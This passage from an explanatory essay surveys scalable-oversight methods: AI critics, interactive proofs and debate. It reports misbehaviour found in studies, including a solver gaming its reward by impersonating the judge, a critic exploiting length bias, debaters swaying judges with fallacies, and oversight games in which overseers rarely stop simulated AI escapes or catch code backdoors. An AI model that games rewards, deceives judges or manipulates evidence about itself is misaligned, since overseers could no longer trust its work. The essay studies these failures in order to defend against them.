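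Jacob Pfau, who later co-wrote the paper with Bowkis, raised similar objections in a comment on Leike's post. He argued that human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes, and that research by copies of one model would lose that protection. Leike agreed this was a concern, but he expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, which would let them notice and correct for shared errors. He also thinks most small judgements in research don't matter much.

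Leike and the OpenAI researcher disagree more sharply about whether models' awareness of being tested has made the evidence unreliable. Leike reports that Anthropic removed a set of training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 especially quick to recognise tests, and that the finished model was less aware of being tested and better behaved. He concludes that this awareness explains little of the improvement in Anthropic's models during 2025. This is useful evidence about those models, but he says he cannot speak for other companies' models, and it does not establish how more capable models will behave.

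When Anthropic announced its weak-to-strong experiment in April, Leike (2026) wrote on X that most alignment research is not very crisp and takes research taste to evaluate. He gave this as the reason for choosing the problem. If agents could discover how to train a strong model with weak supervision, people might use that method to train agents for the vaguer work. It is not yet known whether the experiment's methods work where nobody has the right answers.

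When Anthropic introduced the experiment by Chen and colleagues in August, it called measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", but noted that benchmarks can measure common failures. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, and that their methods may have damaged abilities they did not measure.

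## Helping people judge work they could not judge alone

Leike expects people to keep evaluating the most important results of automated research. Other AI systems could help them by looking for flaws, splitting a long argument into short ones, or debating whether the argument is right. People can examine the work itself, which Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation, or ask where it came from, which he calls process-focused evaluation. For example, someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow its claims, or she can look into its authors' reputation and how other physicists reviewed the book.

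Most judgements combine the two. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be very weak evidence. So a check on an output can become weaker as the system that produced it becomes more capable, even if the checker is just as careful.

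### Critics

People miss many bugs when they read a program. Leike (2023) points out in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people find it much easier to confirm a bug if someone tells them which line is wrong and which input exposes it. An AI critic can give them both details.

Leike sorts tasks into levels. People can reliably judge a level-one task by themselves, and a level-two task with an assistant whose own work is at level one. For example, a program is at level two if people can easily confirm any bug that the assistant points out. If confirming a bug takes a test so complicated that it may have bugs too, people need another assistant to check the test, and the program is at level three.

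He hopes that a lot of alignment research is at level two, where people can confirm any serious flaw a critic finds. But he doesn't know how to tell what level a task is on, and a model may be better at this than its trainers. It could then behave well only on the tasks people can check.

A critic that finds nothing wrong may be looking at good work, or it may be a poor critic. Leike recommends testing critics with planted flaws:

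1. Take a real answer and make a copy with a subtle flaw in it.
2. Show each reviewer either the original or the copy.
3. Give some reviewers the critic's help and others none.
4. Compare how often the two groups find the flaw.

In one experiment, people found more flaws in summaries when they could read critiques written by a model. A weakness of the test is that it used planted flaws, which may not resemble natural ones. A model may also be unusually good at spotting the kind of flaw that a similar model would plant.

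*Tampered ML* (2026) applies the idea to research by planting a realistic flaw in the design of a published machine learning experiment and testing whether AI models notice it. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposes a blind test of whether human safety researchers can find known flaws in AI work. If the researchers missed fairly simple flaws, they could not be expected to catch subtle ones. The proposal's author has not run the test and now thinks most of the plan would not work in its current form.

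There is a little evidence that AI critics can already compete with people on research plans. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a system that simulates a behavioural experiment before criticising its design. On 14 questions that a person, a plain model and the full system had all criticised, raters scored the system's critiques highest and found no real difference between the person's and the plain model's. However, the raters were four of the paper's own authors.

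Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's work. The stronger model solved programming or logic problems, the critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with when the judge heard only the solver's defence. The judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points, and the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as before.

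In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it is plausible that a critic can help only if it notices things the judge would miss and the judge then verifies them. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

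### Splitting up the work or the standard

People can also divide a hard question into parts that they or their assistants can handle. This helps most when every mistake lies inside one of the parts. An air conditioner without an exhaust hose might pass separate inspections of its compressor, its fan and its wiring. None of those inspections covers where the heat goes, so somebody has to think to ask.

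Carlsmith doubts that splitting up the work helps if the reviewers know too little about the subject. He imagines a large team of ordinary online workers evaluating new string theory research. They probably could not do it even if the work were split into small pieces and AI systems debated each point. He worries that human string theorists might be equally unable to judge superhuman research. But he thinks an AI's research is substantially easier to judge when it is at the level of the best human experts, and that level may be enough to automate alignment research.

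People can split the standard into a list of criteria instead of splitting the work. Motwani and colleagues kept adding criteria while training a story-writing model, always giving the newest one half the weight and dividing the rest among the older ones. With fixed lists, the model stopped improving within a few hundred training steps, while the growing list still produced gains after 1,000. The method also raised a model's score on a benchmark of health conversations by 14.6% over the original model. Motwani and colleagues suggest extending the method to research, but they tested it only on fiction and health.

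### How a weak checker can catch a strong liar

The woman with the hot bedroom could check an AI's count of working cooler designs only by recounting them herself or by questioning the AI. Complexity theorists call such questioning an *interactive proof*. A checker with little computing power asks a powerful but untrusted prover a series of questions, some chosen at random so that the prover can't prepare for them.

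Suppose a cooler has two optional parts, a hose and a water tank, and works if it has at least one of them. Let x be 1 if there is a hose and 0 if not, and let y do the same for the tank. Then

p(x, y) = x + y − xy

is 1 for each of the three working designs and 0 for the fourth. Now suppose the AI claims that all four work.

1. The checker asks for a formula in x for p(x, 0) + p(x, 1). Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 must add up to the claimed total.
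2. The true formula is x + 1, which gives a total of 3. To get 4, the AI has to lie again, for instance with 2x + 1.
3. The checker picks a random number, say x = 5. The false formula gives 11, while the true one gives 6. The AI now has to defend the claim that p(5, 0) + p(5, 1) = 11.
4. She repeats this for y. If she picks y = 7, she can work out p(5, 7) = −23 herself, and she compares it with what the AI's last formula gives.

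The AI escapes detection only if its false formula happens to agree with the true one at the number she picks. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if she picks from a million numbers, the AI's chance of escaping detection is at most about two in a million. A cooler with 50 optional parts has about 10^15 possible designs, but she would need only 50 rounds. More complicated formulas can agree at a few more points, but she can compensate by picking from a larger range.

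Around 1990, theorists proved that conversations like this can verify the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computer would take. One such problem is whether a player can force a win in many board games. An audience member at Leike's talk said that each question forces a dishonest prover into a bigger lie, and that they had tried and failed to find an equivalent for ordinary arguments. The method works because p defines exactly which designs count as working. Nobody has such a formula for "a good room cooler" or "a safe AI system".

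### Debate and its loophole

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method for questions that depend on human judgement. One AI defends an answer, another challenges it, and a person decides who won. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a program. The challenger says a function returns the wrong value. The defender traces the function step by step, and the challenger disputes a step that relies on a software library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the challenger replies that the company runs a different version. The person can settle the dispute by checking which version the company runs, without reading the rest of the code.

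Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with little computing power could settle very hard questions by judging a debate, but they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. With real debaters, a dishonest defender can avoid being caught. Suppose it supports a false claim with 1,000 steps, one of them wrong, and neither debater can find the wrong one. The challenger may know that the conclusion is false, but it has to dispute a particular step, and a random pick has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. The judge will usually see a sound step and side with the defender. This is called the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it arose in early debate experiments without anyone trying to cause it.

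In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' *prover-estimator debate*, the challenger instead gives each step a probability of being true, and the defender must pick a step and say whether its probability is too high or too low. In this example, the challenger could give every step 99.9%. That implies about one mistake in 1,000 steps, which is enough to doubt the conclusion. The defender doesn't know where the mistake is and cannot show that any probability is far off, so the challenger now wins when neither side can find the flaw.

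They proved that an honest challenger can win on average against a dishonest defender with comparable computing power. They also proved that an honest defender can always win if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the steps do not overturn the conclusion. The main theorem was originally wrong because of how it defined stability, but they have since corrected it.

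Under these rules, a defender can lose even when the claim is true. If all 1,000 steps were sound, the challenger could still put the probability that each one is sound at 99.9%, and the defender would struggle to show that it was 100%. A programmer could avoid this by supplying many overlapping tests, so that the case for the program does not depend on any one of them. But some correct arguments may have no version that is stable in this way.

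*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improved the guarantee so that it holds for each question, not just on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. In the paper's example, a claim counts as true if most of the 99 papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose the defender says that 66 do, but the claim is false. Then at most 49 do, so the defender has misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. A challenger who checks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of finding a lie, and ten checks find at least one about 95% of the time.

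If the defender says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake would overturn it. A random check might have only a 2% chance of finding that mistake. The new rules let the challenger win by showing that the argument is this fragile.

Checking whether a paper is correct may take a debate of its own, and the chances of finding the lie at each level then multiply. If the chance is one in four at each of five levels, a single debate reaches the lie at the lowest level about once in 1,000 tries. About 3,000 debates would catch it with 95% probability, while checking everything would mean answering nearly ten billion questions. Li and colleagues proved that no rules can do substantially better if human judgement is available only as answers to individual questions.

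The theorems assume that those answers are right and that everyone has agreed how the parts combine. For example, a safety case might rest on ten papers that share an unproven assumption. If the defender states the assumption, the challenger can point out that everything depends on it, but if the defender leaves it out, someone has to notice that counting the papers was the wrong rule for combining them.

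### Experiments on debate

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test in which people who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did better than the assistant alone or people without it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story. Only the debaters could read the story, and a program confirmed which of their quotations were genuine.

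| Help available to the judge | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser, arguing for the wrong answer half the time | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. But some of debate's benefit came from quotations the judges could not have found themselves. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on nine tasks. In most of these, the judge could see all the information the debaters had. Debate again led to more accurate judgments than a single adviser did, but on the tasks where judges could see everything, it gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

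Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the success of oversight changes as the gap in strength between overseer and system grows. They had models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to get past the other, and used the results to predict how often the overseer would succeed across a gap of 400 Elo points. In chess, a player with a 400-point lead would expect to score about ten points in eleven games. The overseer could use models of intermediate strength, each checking the next.

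| Game | Overseer's task | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate's lead is less impressive than it looks, because a judge choosing at random between two sides would also be right half the time. More encouragingly, stronger models were better judges but hardly better at misleading judges. With backdoors, however, stronger models improved more as attackers than as inspectors. The debates also assumed that the two debaters would not work together to deceive the judge.

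These studies used debate to judge finished answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate to train a model, which tests the method against a system that is learning to win. A Gemini model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker Gemini model rewarded it for solutions that looked correct. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. Late in training, nearly all its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic.

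Accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there when the critic trained alongside the solver. Training against the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap. The stability is more useful than the two extra points, because people without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer, which also limits how well a critic can explain a subtle error. When they instead rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. They have not yet tried debate training on tasks without clear answers.

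### Human judges and persuasive machines

Alignment research often has no clear answers, so the quality of the human judge matters more there. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgements about little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but questioning a single adviser did not help.

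A score of 57.6% is a real improvement on where people started, but it is not high for a choice between two statements. The percentages would fit a group of 92 people, and coin tosses would often produce a similar score in a group that size. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy. Discussion among the judges added nothing to what they had gained from reading the debate. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

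Debaters can also win by style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to an early impression. These tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The study used only tricks that had swayed at least one AI judge, so an average debater's tricks might have less effect, though training a debater would similarly select for whatever works.

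Debate relies on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that this advantage was smaller when AI models did the arguing than when people did. When people had little confidence in their initial view, models were as persuasive arguing for falsehoods as for truths. This is a bad sign for delegated research, since people usually ask for help with questions they are unsure about. However, the models in these conversations had no opponent, as they would in a debate.

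*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that two AI experts work together to resolve their disagreement instead of trying to win. This gives them less reason to use tricks, but perhaps also less reason to look hard for each other's mistakes.

### Learning from tasks that people can check

If people can't judge a system's output even with help, they can study how it behaves on work they can judge. Suppose they can grade physics problems at difficulty levels one and two but not three. Carlsmith suggests training a model on level one and testing it on level two. If it does well, that is some evidence that training on levels one and two would carry over to level three.

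Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, argued in February 2025 that AI can learn to do research that its trainers cannot grade. Similarly, universities grade students on problems with known answers, and some of those students later solve problems that their teachers could not. Habits such as checking one's assumptions help with both kinds of problem, so training that rewards them on problems with known answers may also produce them in research that trainers cannot grade.

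The objection is that nobody can confirm the transfer without being able to grade work at level three. Imagine one model that has learned to reason well and another that has learned to write whatever its graders accept. If the graders are reliable at levels one and two, the models give the same answers there, so more correct answers at level two would not help anyone tell them apart. At level three they may differ, but nobody can grade their work. In the weak-to-strong experiments, for example, a method that worked on mathematics made the student worse at judging code, and the researchers knew this only because they had the correct answers for both.

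A partial remedy is to hide from the model that a task is checkable. Researchers could give it problems that look open but whose answers they already know, and see whether its work gets worse. This would expose the second model unless it could recognise the test. Carlsmith accepts that such studies fail with a model that deliberately manipulates the evidence about itself, which is why he gives so much weight to detecting schemers.

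He also mentions training a model to imitate a trusted researcher so closely that people can rely on it wherever they would rely on her. This again depends on transfer, because the imitation would have to hold up on new problems. Tools that show what a model is trying to do would provide more direct evidence. With good enough tools, people could know that a model was doing its best even if they couldn't follow its work, though its best might still be wrong.

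### Asking what the goal means

All these methods assume that people have asked for the right thing, and an AI can help them do that by asking questions before it starts. In the earlier example with eight unstated requirements, a design that met each one 80% of the time was good only 17% of the time. If the AI asks about three of the requirements and meets those three, the figure rises to 33%. If it asks about all eight, every accepted design is good, but the woman who wants a cooler has to answer eight questions and the AI has to know which eight to ask.

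The measured effects are more modest. *Beyond expert users* found that conversation never fully made up for missing preferences, but that detailed descriptions of the items helped. This suggests that an AI should show people concrete options as well as ask abstract questions. For example, it could offer her a quiet cooler and a cheap one, and let her choose. If she was equally likely to want either, her choice supplies one bit of the missing information.

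Questions from the person to the AI are less clearly useful, and the person has to know what is unclear before asking about it. Khan and colleagues included a version of debate in which the judge could ask for clarification after each round. Elasky and colleagues left questions out because, in preliminary trials, letting an AI judge ask them had no significant effect on its accuracy.

### The judgement that remains

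Each method replaces the original judgement with a different one, which a person still has to make.

| Method | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|
| AI critic | Whether each flaw is real and serious, and how far to trust the critic when it finds none |
| Splitting the work | Whether the parts cover the whole question |
| List of criteria | Which criteria matter, and when the list needs another |
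| Interactive proof | Whether the formula describes what she wants |
| Debate | The narrow question left at the end, and whether the agreed rule combines the answers correctly |
| Training on checkable tasks | Whether the tasks nobody can check are similar enough |
| Looking inside the model | Whether the tools show what the model is really trying to do |
| Clarifying questions | Which of the readings she wants, and whether the right one is among them |
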